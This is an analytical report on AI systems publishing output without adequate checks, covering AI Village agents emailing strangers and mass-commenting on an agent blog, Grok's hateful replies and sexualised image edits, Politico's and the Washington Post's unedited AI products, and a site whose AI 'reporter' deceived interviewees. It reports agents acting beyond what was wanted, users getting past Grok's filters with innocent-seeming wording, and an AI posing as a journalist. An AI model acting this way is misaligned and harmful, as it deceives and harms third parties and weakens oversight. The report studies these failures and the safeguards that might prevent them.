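Taking away the email accounts instead would have ended much of the experiment, since the agents also use their Google accounts to sign in to other websites and to answer people who write to them. Willison at first thought an instruction was a poor substitute for disabling the accounts. He then realised that the agents control whole computers with open internet access, so an agent without an account could register for free webmail elsewhere. Some instruction was therefore necessary whether or not the accounts were disabled.

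This is a good argument for having the instruction, but a weaker one for relying on it alone. Opening a new account is harder than using an existing one, and in September 2025 CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, had already obstructed the agents when they tried to recruit people for a study. Sage could also have kept the accounts but set the mail system to hold any message to an address that had never written to the agent. This rule would have caught the note to Pike without anyone having to read it, while letting replies through. It would also have held up legitimate first messages, such as those to a venue or supplier, until somebody released them.

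### Whether it held in 2026

According to AI Digest's summary, the agents stopped their email campaigns at once and began preparing contributions to open-source projects as a different form of kindness. These would have gone to the same sort of people, and 37 minutes after the first rule Binksmith added a second, against pull requests and comments on GitHub. The agents then spent the afternoon building a web form where people could ask for help.

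Published accounts of the following months describe no second mass mailing. In February 2026 the agents had to get a public park cleaned, a task for which they might well have sent hundreds of emails in 2025. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* describes them recruiting through articles, social media and a sign-up form, and 13 people volunteered. It also mentions a reply from San Francisco's parks department, so somebody had presumably contacted the department first, but it doesn't explain who did or with what permission.

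In April the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders, and their outreach moved to websites. One agent posted fundraising updates in a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the account name Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot), and readers voted them down. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the same agent tried to post on Hacker News and LessWrong, two other discussion sites. A ban on unsolicited email didn't cover posting on these sites.

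Sage responded by widening the rule. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, a post by the agent gemini-3-1-pro, quotes the new wording, which banned all unsolicited outreach to humans, including posts on websites "that haven't expressed their interest". The agent wrote that it had cancelled a campaign on one site as a result. The instruction changed what the agents did, but each version covered only what staff had thought to include.

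Since mid-April, Sage has required agents to get staff approval before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people. The agent submits the recipient and the text through a request tool, and staff decide whether the message would provide "substantial value" to the person receiving it. Binksmith says that Sage introduced the tool because agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it at all. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to message other AI systems.

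AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, another model-written summary, records that a bug lost the first day's requests and that approvals were slow afterwards. The campaign raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience, since viewers had been the main donors in 2025 and could no longer chat with the agents. The approval rule may also have reduced donations, but the two years differed in too many ways to tell by how much.

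The new gate still depends on the agents' cooperation. They have to submit their messages, and if staff refuse one, the software only prompts the agent not to send it. The Gmail account works as before. The gate falls between two opposing pieces of advice. IMDA, as described earlier, prefers controls built into the system to instructions in a prompt. The Apache Software Foundation, in guidance for the open-source projects it supports, argues that telling an agent not to post stops it from posting, while telling a person to review does not. The Village's experience supports Apache only weakly. The mass emailing stopped after an instruction, but agents that happened to comply over a few months might not do so under a different goal or after a change of model.

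The exemption for other AI systems has greatly affected where the agents write. In the 2026 fundraiser, they directed most of their promotion at other agents. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Few people had to read them, so the harm was probably slight, but the rule had done little to reduce how much the agents wrote.

Sage has opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who should be able to find out how often agents bypass the request tool by comparing the messages agents sent with the ones staff approved. The bypass rate matters more as the project grows, and Kozobarich counts 27 agents running eight hours a day.

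Sage's rules apply only to its own agents, and other agents now email strangers too. In September 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier published some of the unsolicited messages he now receives in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026). The same month, OpenAI said that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on public image-hosting sites, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its rogue agents posted 53 ChatGPT users' images online*.

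## Grok: a chatbot that answers in public on X

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it privately, but xAI also runs an account named @Grok on X, formerly Twitter. When a user tags the account in a conversation, the model writes a reply or edits an image, and the software immediately posts the result publicly. The account has failed badly at least three times. Changes to its instructions caused the failures of May and July 2025, and the failure that began in December 2025 came from what it let users do with photographs.

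### How a public reply differs from a private one

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) reports in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* that whatever @Grok produces in a public thread is public by default. (PIPEDA is Canada's federal privacy law for businesses.) When someone uses Grok's own app or website, or the chat window inside X, other people can see a result only if the user shares a link to it.

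The user of a private chatbot acts as a check, because they can ignore a bad answer and nobody else sees it. On X, strangers may read the answer before the person who asked for it does, and it may harm a third person, such as the subject of a photograph. The model also responds to what is already in the thread, where some of the people posting want it to give bad answers.

Microsoft ran into this problem in March 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

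A social network can normally suspend a misbehaving bot that another company runs. But X and xAI have had the same parent company since March 2025, so X was not an independent check on Grok's account.

Human review of every reply before posting would suit Grok poorly, because a reply in a live argument loses most of its value if it arrives an hour late. X does have volunteers rate AI-written fact-checking notes before they appear, but for Grok's replies it is more practical to check the output automatically, limit what users can ask for, and review changes to the system.

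### May 2025: a prompt change that bypassed review

On 14 May 2025, @Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. The replies went on for a few hours. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed the claims.

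VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the explanation xAI posted the next day. The company said somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change told the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," the company wrote. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the same sentence and adds that xAI had reversed the change.

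xAI named nobody and did not explain how the change got past review. The @Grok account posted replies blaming a "rogue employee", but these are not evidence, because the model apparently had no access to information about who had edited its instructions. xAI's disclosures suggest that its software would run a prompt that nobody had approved. If so, staff were supposed to follow the review process, but the system did not enforce it.

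A similar change had reached Grok's prompt three months earlier. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, describes an instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users, who could read Grok's prompts at the time, spotted the line, and xAI removed it. Babuschkin commented that "the system is working as it should". Review did catch the change after it went live, but xAI still had no reliable way to stop an employee from changing the prompt without approval.

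After the May incident, xAI promised three things:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- A team would be on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Only the second of these measures can stop a bad change before it takes effect. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders find a bad instruction, as they did in February, but someone who secretly changes the live prompt can leave the public copy unchanged. The monitoring team can shorten an incident once it has started.

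A simple test would probably have caught the May change, if xAI's systems had required one. Even if the new instruction had affected only 2% of replies, running the edited prompt on 150 recent questions would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one bad answer. A reviewer could have recognized that answer without knowing anything about South Africa, because the subject was irrelevant to questions about topics such as baseball.

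### July 2025: old instructions return

Less than eight weeks after those promises, @Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting. In one post it called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company updated some code that feeds into the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly added a set of instructions that xAI had stopped using, and it was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

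xAI tested the instructions separately and identified three that had caused the trouble. One told the model that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post in its response, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to the company, these lines led the model to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views users had expressed in a thread, including hate speech. Musk called the bot "too compliant to user prompts".

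xAI described the May change as unauthorised but not this one, so someone may well have reviewed it. But a reviewer sees the edited lines of code and may not see the full instructions that the model will receive as a result. A better check would compare the complete prompt before and after each update, which a program can do in seconds, and hold the release if the new prompt contained any line that nobody had approved.

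A reviewer who saw the old instructions might still have approved them, because matching the tone of a conversation is ordinary advice for a sociable chatbot. It does little harm in a thread about baseball but becomes dangerous when the other people in the thread are neo-Nazis. To discover this before release, xAI would have had to test the prompt on hostile threads as well as normal ones. Whatever testing it did failed to catch the problem. It could have run the experiments that it later used to find the three lines as part of that testing.

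xAI said that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. The 16 hours ended at about 3 p.m., so if "morning" means Pacific time, the account went on posting for at least three hours after staff knew about the problem. They could have switched it off first and looked for the cause afterwards, since the worst result of an unnecessary pause would have been a few hours without a chatbot.

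The company then removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new prompt. Publishing the prompt would help prevent a repeat only if the public copy included everything that other code adds to it before it reaches the model.

### December 2025: editing photographs of real people

@Grok could generate images from March 2025 and edit them from about April. In July xAI replaced the image model with Grok Imagine, which kept people's faces more recognisable in edited pictures. X then made editing much easier. The dates below come from the Canadian regulator's findings and from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online abuse.

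| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | X adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including those that other users have posted |
| 28 December | xAI and X become aware, by their own account, that people are using Grok to make sexual images of others without consent; @Grok posts an apology for a sexualised image of two girls |
| 29 December | Use of the image feature surges, shortly after Musk announces one-click editing |
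| 9 January 2026 | X restricts the feature to paying users |
| 14 January | X adds technical restrictions on edits that undress people |

The button took users to Grok's website, where they could download the edited picture or post it on X. When users tagged @Grok under a photograph instead, the account posted the result itself.

X and xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "adversarial users" got around Grok's safeguards by asking for sexual images in words that seemed innocent. This suggests that the safeguards depended at least partly on the wording of the request. A check on the finished picture would not have depended on that wording.

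The problem was detected fairly quickly, four or five days after the button appeared, but the response was much slower. The first and second restrictions came 12 and 17 days after detection, although xAI could have switched off image editing on 28 December and left Grok's text replies running. In July, it had disabled the whole bot within hours.

### Estimating the number of images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated how many sexualised images Grok posted to X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. This whole period falls between the day the companies say they learned of the problem and the day they first restricted the feature.

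CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that the feature produced in that time. It then used an AI tool to identify photorealistic, sexualised images of people. For images of children, CCDH used an AI-assisted process and had people confirm that the person shown was clearly under 18.

| | Found in the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 (65%) | about 3 million |
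| Those that appear to show children | 101 (0.5%) | about 23,000 |

The estimate of 23,000 for children is based on only 101 images. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, so some later accounts are wrong to treat 23,000 as a minimum.

The larger figure depends heavily on CCDH's definition, which covered any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as more explicit ones. CCDH did not look at the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many of the 3 million images showed people who had not consented, or how many were made from pictures that were already sexualised.

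Two other counts support the general scale. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand, according to a syndicated version of the article, *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images, mostly from the last week of December, and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. The share had fallen to nearly 10% by 13–14 January, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's summary of that work.

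Most of that drop seems to have come before the technical restrictions of 14 January. Limiting the feature to paying users may have caused much of it, even though this involved no checks on individual images. Bad publicity and unannounced changes to the filters could also have contributed.

### Which gate would have stopped the images

Reviewing every image by hand would have been a large but possible job. Grok produced about 418,000 images a day in the period that CCDH studied. Checking each one for five seconds would have taken about 580 hours a day, or 73 people working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would have seen a lot of abusive material, and five seconds is not long enough to tell whether somebody consented to a picture.

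An automated check on finished images looks much more practical. CCDH's tool had an F1 score of 95%. The score combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged. If a nonprofit could run such a tool within weeks of the event, xAI could presumably have run one before posting. But a filter that missed one sexualised image in 20 would still have let through about 150,000 of the estimated 3 million. It would also have blocked lawful pictures of invented people and consenting adults, because it could not detect consent from an image.

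For that reason, the best safeguard was probably to limit the editing function itself. X could have let only the account that posted a photograph edit it. That rule is easy to enforce and doesn't require judging the picture. X would also have needed an image filter, because determined users would have saved other people's photographs and uploaded them again, but the rule would have stopped users from editing someone else's post with one click.

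The current safeguards are harder to assess. In June 2026, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* reported that Wired had found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. The same month, the Canadian regulator concluded that the companies had added several layers of protection but had not shown that these protections worked.

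The regulator had also asked how many harmful images Grok had made. X said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the images made on Grok's own app and website. Without such a count, an operator can't calculate what share of harmful images its checks catch, and would have trouble telling whether a new check had helped.

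### Why the checks were weak

The evidence about xAI's motives is mostly indirect, and part of it concerns the kind of product the company wanted. Nolan reported in February 2025 that Grok had fewer guardrails than some competitors, which Musk presented as a way to make it "maximally truth-seeking". Its "Unhinged Mode" offered answers that xAI described as "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive". xAI sells unfiltered answers, so a check that wrongly blocks rude but harmless replies removes part of what its customers came for, and the same rate of wrongly blocked replies does more harm to xAI than it would to a bank.

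Speed is another likely reason. xAI built Grok 3, its main model in early 2025, from scratch in about a year, and Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, called that timescale unprecedented. This shows that the company was in a hurry, but not that it dropped any particular check to save time.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. Three people could review and test a few prompt changes a day, but they couldn't monitor the account at all hours, since keeping even one person on duty takes at least five people working 40-hour weeks. If the round-the-clock team that xAI promised in May 2025 existed throughout, it must have drawn on other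 staff.

Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". Virginia and Oregon make a similar allegation in lawsuits filed in November 2026 against SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Virginia's claim that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in letting users make such images. Harrison Dupré also writes that Musk first responded to the undressed pictures by laughing at them, and that he praised X's user growth while they were spreading.

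Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, describes a report that put sexual uses at "well over half" of Grok's traffic. This shows user demand some months after December, but it is weak evidence of what managers intended that month.

xAI and X reject this picture and put the blame on users. They told the Canadian regulator that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that the person who types a request decides how Grok uses the personal information in it. The regulator disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it to the public as a business. The companies' argument is also hard to apply to the earlier failures. The podcast that asked about baseball did nothing to bring on a reply about South Africa.

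In response to the lawsuits, X said that "protecting children is non-negotiable", that people had worked aggressively to get around its safeguards, and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them. Twelve days was not prompt for a feature that, by CCDH's estimate, was producing about 190 sexualised images a minute. xAI has sued a user whom it accuses of generating illegal images of children.

Musk has denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok, according to *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026). @Grok's 28 December apology concerned a sexualised image of girls and did not mention nudity, so it does not directly contradict him.

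### Where the investigations stand

As of early December 2026, neither the British nor the European investigation of X over Grok had produced a decision.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, lists the later steps. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so the case concerns only X. Later that month it announced a behavioural audit, in which its researchers would use their own accounts and devices to examine X and Grok.

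On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that its researchers had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X. This fault had no direct connection to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it, so Ofcom set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content. It made no findings on those duties and may return to them if new information appears.

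The Grok images remain part of the narrowed case. Ofcom is still investigating whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content on its service, and illegal content includes intimate images shared without consent and sexual images of children. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must publish provisional findings and let the company respond before making a final decision. It could then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom aims to publish another update before the end of 2026.

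The European case deals more directly with change review. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the investigation on 26 January. The Act requires a very large platform to send the Commission a risk assessment before deploying a function with a critical impact on its risks, and the Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She described the investigation as still pending on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

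The Commission has already fined X €120 million under the same law, but for other breaches, including one involving its blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support.

Canada has got further, with its privacy commissioner finding in June that both companies had broken the law. The commissioner's office said in a news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), that xAI's image tool had launched without proper safeguards. The companies disagreed with the findings but promised quarterly reports and independent audits until they had resolved the problem. According to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, they refused to suspend the tool in the meantime, and the commissioner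 has no power to order them to.

Lawsuits may put more pressure on the companies. Clubic reports that SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock-market listing. That is about €150 for each of the 3 million sexualised images estimated by CCDH, far more than an automated check of each image would have cost.

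## Politico: news summaries and reports published without editors

Politico, an American news outlet that covers politics and policy, released two AI products in 2024 and 2025 that published text no editor had checked. Its journalists' union took the company to arbitration, in which an outside arbitrator decides a dispute under a union contract, and won. Politico's readers, unlike people reading Grok's replies on X, had reason to expect that an editor had checked anything published under the outlet's name.

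### Two products outside the editing system

Politico used the first product, Live Summaries, during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and that year's vice-presidential debate. An AI system summarised each event as it happened, and the summaries appeared near the top of Politico's homepage. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the union's account of the ruling, the arbitrator found that Politico published the summaries without human editing and outside the system its staff normally use. The arbitrator also found that the summaries contained factual errors and lacked context, and that Politico did not correct them.

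*Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025) gives the union's examples. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union says these errors were removed without following the usual correction procedure. That fits the arbitrator's finding if the text disappeared with no correction notice, in which case readers of the false version never learned it was wrong.

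It is less clear whether editors were monitoring the summaries. MediaPost's *AI Fail* describes a Politico tool called LETO, apparently the one that produced them, as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. If so, editors were at best reviewing the summaries after publication.

A program could have caught the stylebook violation by searching each summary for banned phrases before posting it. Catching the misattributed actions would have required someone who was following the event, but Politico presumably had reporters doing that on both occasions.

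The second product, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. Subscribers to Politico Pro, an expensive service for people who work on policy, could ask for a report on almost any subject. The tool used Politico's archive to write about 500 words, and no editor saw the result. Each report had a headline and cited articles by named journalists.

Staff tested the tool and taped printouts of the results to a newsroom wall. Tani (2025), in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, reproduces one test, which asked what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. Its output described the weavers' concerns about a House committee's data privacy proposal, with a citation, and the plumbers' support for a bill to cut taxes on tips.

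A lobbyist might well ask about a real trade association that Politico had never covered. If the tool invented a position for that association in the same way, the error would be much harder to spot than one about left-handed plumbers, a group no paying subscriber would ask about.

Another report referred to "the potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. The Supreme Court overturned it in 2022, and Politico had broken the news months in advance. The report also said Indiana Republicans were considering a special session on abortion, so the tool had probably retold an old article in the present tense.

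These two errors call for different checks. A program that searched the archive for each named organisation would have found no Basket Weavers Guild and could have held the report back. Checking the abortion report against its source would probably have confirmed it, because the source was accurate when Politico published it. The program would have had to compare the source article's date with the report's to catch that error, or at least show the article's date to the reader. Politico's product team fixed some of the errors that journalists pointed out, including the one about Roe.

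### The contract and Politico's defence

The union, the PEN Guild, represented more than 270 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. Its first contract, ratified in 2024, had two clauses on AI. One required 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduced AI tools that would materially affect people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. The other, which MediaPost quotes in full, covered AI used to "supplement or assist" in newsgathering, including collecting and organising information. Such use had to meet Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight".

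The second clause does not define oversight. It could mean an editor who reads every item, or one who samples a few each week and can switch the tool off. Politico's two products had neither, so the case could be decided without settling which the clause requires.

The union filed its first formal complaints in August 2024. The hearing took place on 11 July 2025, and Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, later obtained the transcript. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, was asked whether he would publish some of Report-Builder's faulty output as articles. He answered that the information "does not reflect reality, so in that sense, no" (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). MediaPost quotes another of his answers, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article".

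Schatz argued that Report-Builder was "outside the newsroom", and so not subject to newsroom standards, because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial workers didn't review its output. This is close to circular, because the union was complaining about that lack of review. By the same reasoning, any publisher could avoid its own standards by giving a product to its engineers.

Politico had a better argument when it compared the tool to a search engine for its own reporting, since nobody expects an editor to approve each page of search results. But a search engine points to articles that somebody has already edited, so a search for the Basket Weavers Guild would have returned nothing. Report-Builder wrote new sentences and put Politico's brand on them. Politico also told users prominently that the tool was still in beta (a test version), and told Tani that a customisable summary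 was the feature its subscribers had requested most.

### Speed against accuracy

The arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had broken the contract with both products. It had given the union no notice or chance to bargain and had provided no human oversight. The union quotes him as writing that AI "is the clear winner" if a publisher is willing to give up accuracy and accountability for speed, but that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human work if accuracy and accountability come first. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* adds that he called some of Report-Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd".

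The words "as used in these instances" limit the arbitrator's finding to two unsupervised products, judged against a contract in which Politico had already promised oversight. A publisher without such a contract could still accept more errors in return for speed, and most American journalists don't have a union to stop it.

Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, said they respected the decision. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) prints their statement to staff in full. The statement is mostly about competition. They listed three new products that were changing how people find news, named Google, Apple and Meta as rivals for readers' attention, and wrote that "we must adapt quickly".

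Politico's owner, Axel Springer, was also pushing for the use of AI. Its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, has said that employees need not explain why they use AI and "only have to explain if you didn't use AI". Under that rule, anyone who wanted to delay a product so editors could read its output would presumably have had to justify the delay.

Cost probably explains the lack of an editor better for Report-Builder than for Live Summaries. Suppose an editor costs $60 an hour. Spending ten minutes on a convention summary then costs $10, or a fiftieth of a cent per reader if 50,000 people read it. Checking a 500-word report against the archive might take half an hour and cost $30, for a single subscriber who would have to wait for it. Politico could therefore have afforded to review Live Summaries before publication, with a short delay. Reviewing every Report-Builder report first would have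 turned an instant tool into a slow research service, so it would have made more sense to search the reports for unknown names and check a sample each week.

Politico added neither. After months of talks, it agreed in 2026 to close Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This ended the errors, but subscribers also lost whatever use they had been getting from the reports.

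Business Insider, which Axel Springer also owns, had published fewer than a dozen AI-written stories by December 2025. People oversaw all of them, and one needed a minor correction (Tani, 2025, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*). That is far too few stories to estimate an error rate, but it shows how much less a publisher may put out when a person has to read every story.

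### The Washington Post's podcasts

On 10 December 2025 the Washington Post announced "Your Personal Podcast", an app feature that turns Post articles into an audio briefing for each user. Users can choose topics and computer-generated hosts. Within 48 hours, four people at the paper had described mistakes to Tani, ranging from mispronounced names to misattributed or invented quotations. Sometimes the podcast presented a source's opinion as the Post's position.

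The Post's own staff had warned it about problems with the podcast's scripts. Tani (2025) obtained the results of three rounds of internal tests, reported in *'Iterate through'*, in which people marked scripts as pass or fail. The newsroom's testers judged whether each script was publishable. Between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. The internal review concluded that more small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much and might add risk. The product team still recommended releasing the podcast, labelling it as a work in progress and continuing to "iterate through the remaining issues" with the newsroom.

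The failure rates somewhat overstate the problem, because testers were told to fail a script whenever they were in doubt. The Post wanted as full a list of faults as possible, and some were probably minor. But even if half the failures in the best round were over-cautious, about a third of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish.

Unlike at Politico, people at the Post reviewed the system before its release and found the problem. But they had no power to stop the launch once managers had decided to go ahead, so their testing only informed the managers of the risk they were taking.

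The Post did have an automated check on individual scripts. Bailey Kattleman, its head of product and design, told NPR that one language model turns an article into a short audio script, a second model checks the script for accuracy, and the software then joins the scripts together for a synthetic voice to read out. *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025) reports both this process and the Post's advice to listeners, in a note in the app, to "verify information" against the source material.

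If the second model was running at launch, it missed at least some invented quotations. An ordinary text search could have caught those, because the original article was available to check them against. The same search would have prevented Ars Technica's retraction. It would not have caught a real quotation attributed to the wrong speaker, or a source's view presented as the paper's. Catching those errors would still have required a person or a better model.

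Editors may also have been able to review the Post's personal episodes without checking a separate one for every listener, which would be impossible. If the Post makes one script per article and reuses it in many episodes, an editor could approve each script once and let the software combine the approved ones. Offering several styles of host would mean approving one script per style for each article, however many listeners there were.

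Leaving the check to listeners looks like the weakest option. Kattleman told NPR that a main aim was to reach younger people on the go, and someone listening on the walk to work is unlikely to stop and compare a quotation with the article. Listeners would also have to check everything, since the note doesn't indicate which parts are doubtful.

The Post responded that the podcast was a beta. A spokesperson said that products go through research, design and development before a beta release, and that the company launches them fully only if customers like them. In TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, the paper said it would carry on. A product executive at a rival told Tani that the effort was justified because users often ask for personalised features.

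The Post already knew that its personal podcast scripts were often wrong when it released the beta. A beta is a reasonable way to test demand, but the Post could have done that with a few hundred volunteers, or with episodes made only of scripts that an editor had approved. The newsroom's union objected that the paper issues corrections for errors in its stories and asked why it should support technology "held to a different, lower standard". Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, told staff that the errors had been "frustrating for all of us".

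### A news site with an invented reporter

In April 2026 a reporter called Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, to ask for comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen already had the article's full title, asked loaded questions and offered only a written interview. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies.

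Chen almost certainly does not exist. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston traced the email to The Wire by Acutus, a site that had published 94 articles since opening on 29 December 2025. The site described its work as independent, expert-sourced journalism but named no editors or reporters. A commercial AI detector classed 69% of the articles as fully machine-written, 28% as partly machine-written, and the remaining three articles as written by people.

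Most of what is known about how the site worked comes from code that its operators left visible to any visitor. The code included a form for entering a topic, background information and suggested questions for an "AI interviewer", with a button to generate the story. Completed interviews were to "appear here for review", so the designers had at least planned for somebody to look at them. Johnston infers that Chen was the interviewer. Chen had emailed PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, in February, according to the group's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. A Harvard Business School professor had also given the site his thoughts, apparently believing that independent journalists ran it.

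Once the software had drafted a story, an automated reviewer scored it on points such as the accuracy of quotations and the quality of sources. It also proposed corrections, which somebody then had to accept or dismiss. The site's public database recorded the time of each decision:

| Step | Recorded result |
|---|---|
| From the first correction settled to the last | Median of 44 seconds |
| From the last correction settled to publication | Median of 10 seconds |
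| Articles published with the overall status "needs_revision" | 42 of 94 |

This looks like nominal review. Ten seconds is not enough to reread a full-length article after changing it, and the software let the user publish an article that had failed. But the timing started when the user settled the first correction, so somebody could have read the whole article before that. The status may also date from before the corrections, in which case some of the 42 articles had improved by the time they were published.

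Having a more careful person approve the articles might not have helped much. Johnston found that more than a third of them read like paid advocacy, and that many matched the interests of clients of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm whose president was one of the few people to share the site's work. If the slant was deliberate, whoever approved the articles wanted it there, and human review does little good when the person who controls it wants the harmful output. The same would be true if Rathbun's operator ordered the attack on Shambaugh.

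Johnston's evidence on who ran and paid for the site is circumstantial. Novus lists among its clients a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund said it had not known about the platform and that a vendor had apparently used it. In a statement reproduced by Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, the fund said it had ended the vendor's contract. OpenAI says it has given the fund no money or other support.

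The site had few readers. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) found in August that the site was still online but had published nothing since the exposure. The article also reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, was tracking more than 3,700 AI spam news sites, up from 277 in June 2023. People who answered Chen's emails were probably harmed more than readers were, since they gave interviews to software posing as a journalist. Checking the articles would have been too late to protect them, so the operators would have had to review the emails before sending them, or at least sign them honestly.

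### Labels, editors and the law

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires publishers to label AI-generated text unless a person has reviewed it and the publisher takes editorial responsibility for it. A publisher that takes responsibility for text nobody has read must therefore still label it.

The Politico products came before the EU's labelling rule. Live Summaries covered a party convention on a public homepage, so similar text published in the EU today would need a label unless an editor had reviewed it. Report-Builder wrote each report for one subscriber, and it is debatable whether that counts as publishing to inform the public. Schatz's argument that the tool sat outside the newsroom would not have exempted its reports, because he was saying that nobody in the newsroom had reviewed them.

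An operation like Acutus would have trouble meeting either condition. The European Commission's guidelines exclude cursory approval, and settling an article's corrections in 44 seconds can fairly be called cursory. An anonymous site would also struggle to show who held editorial responsibility.

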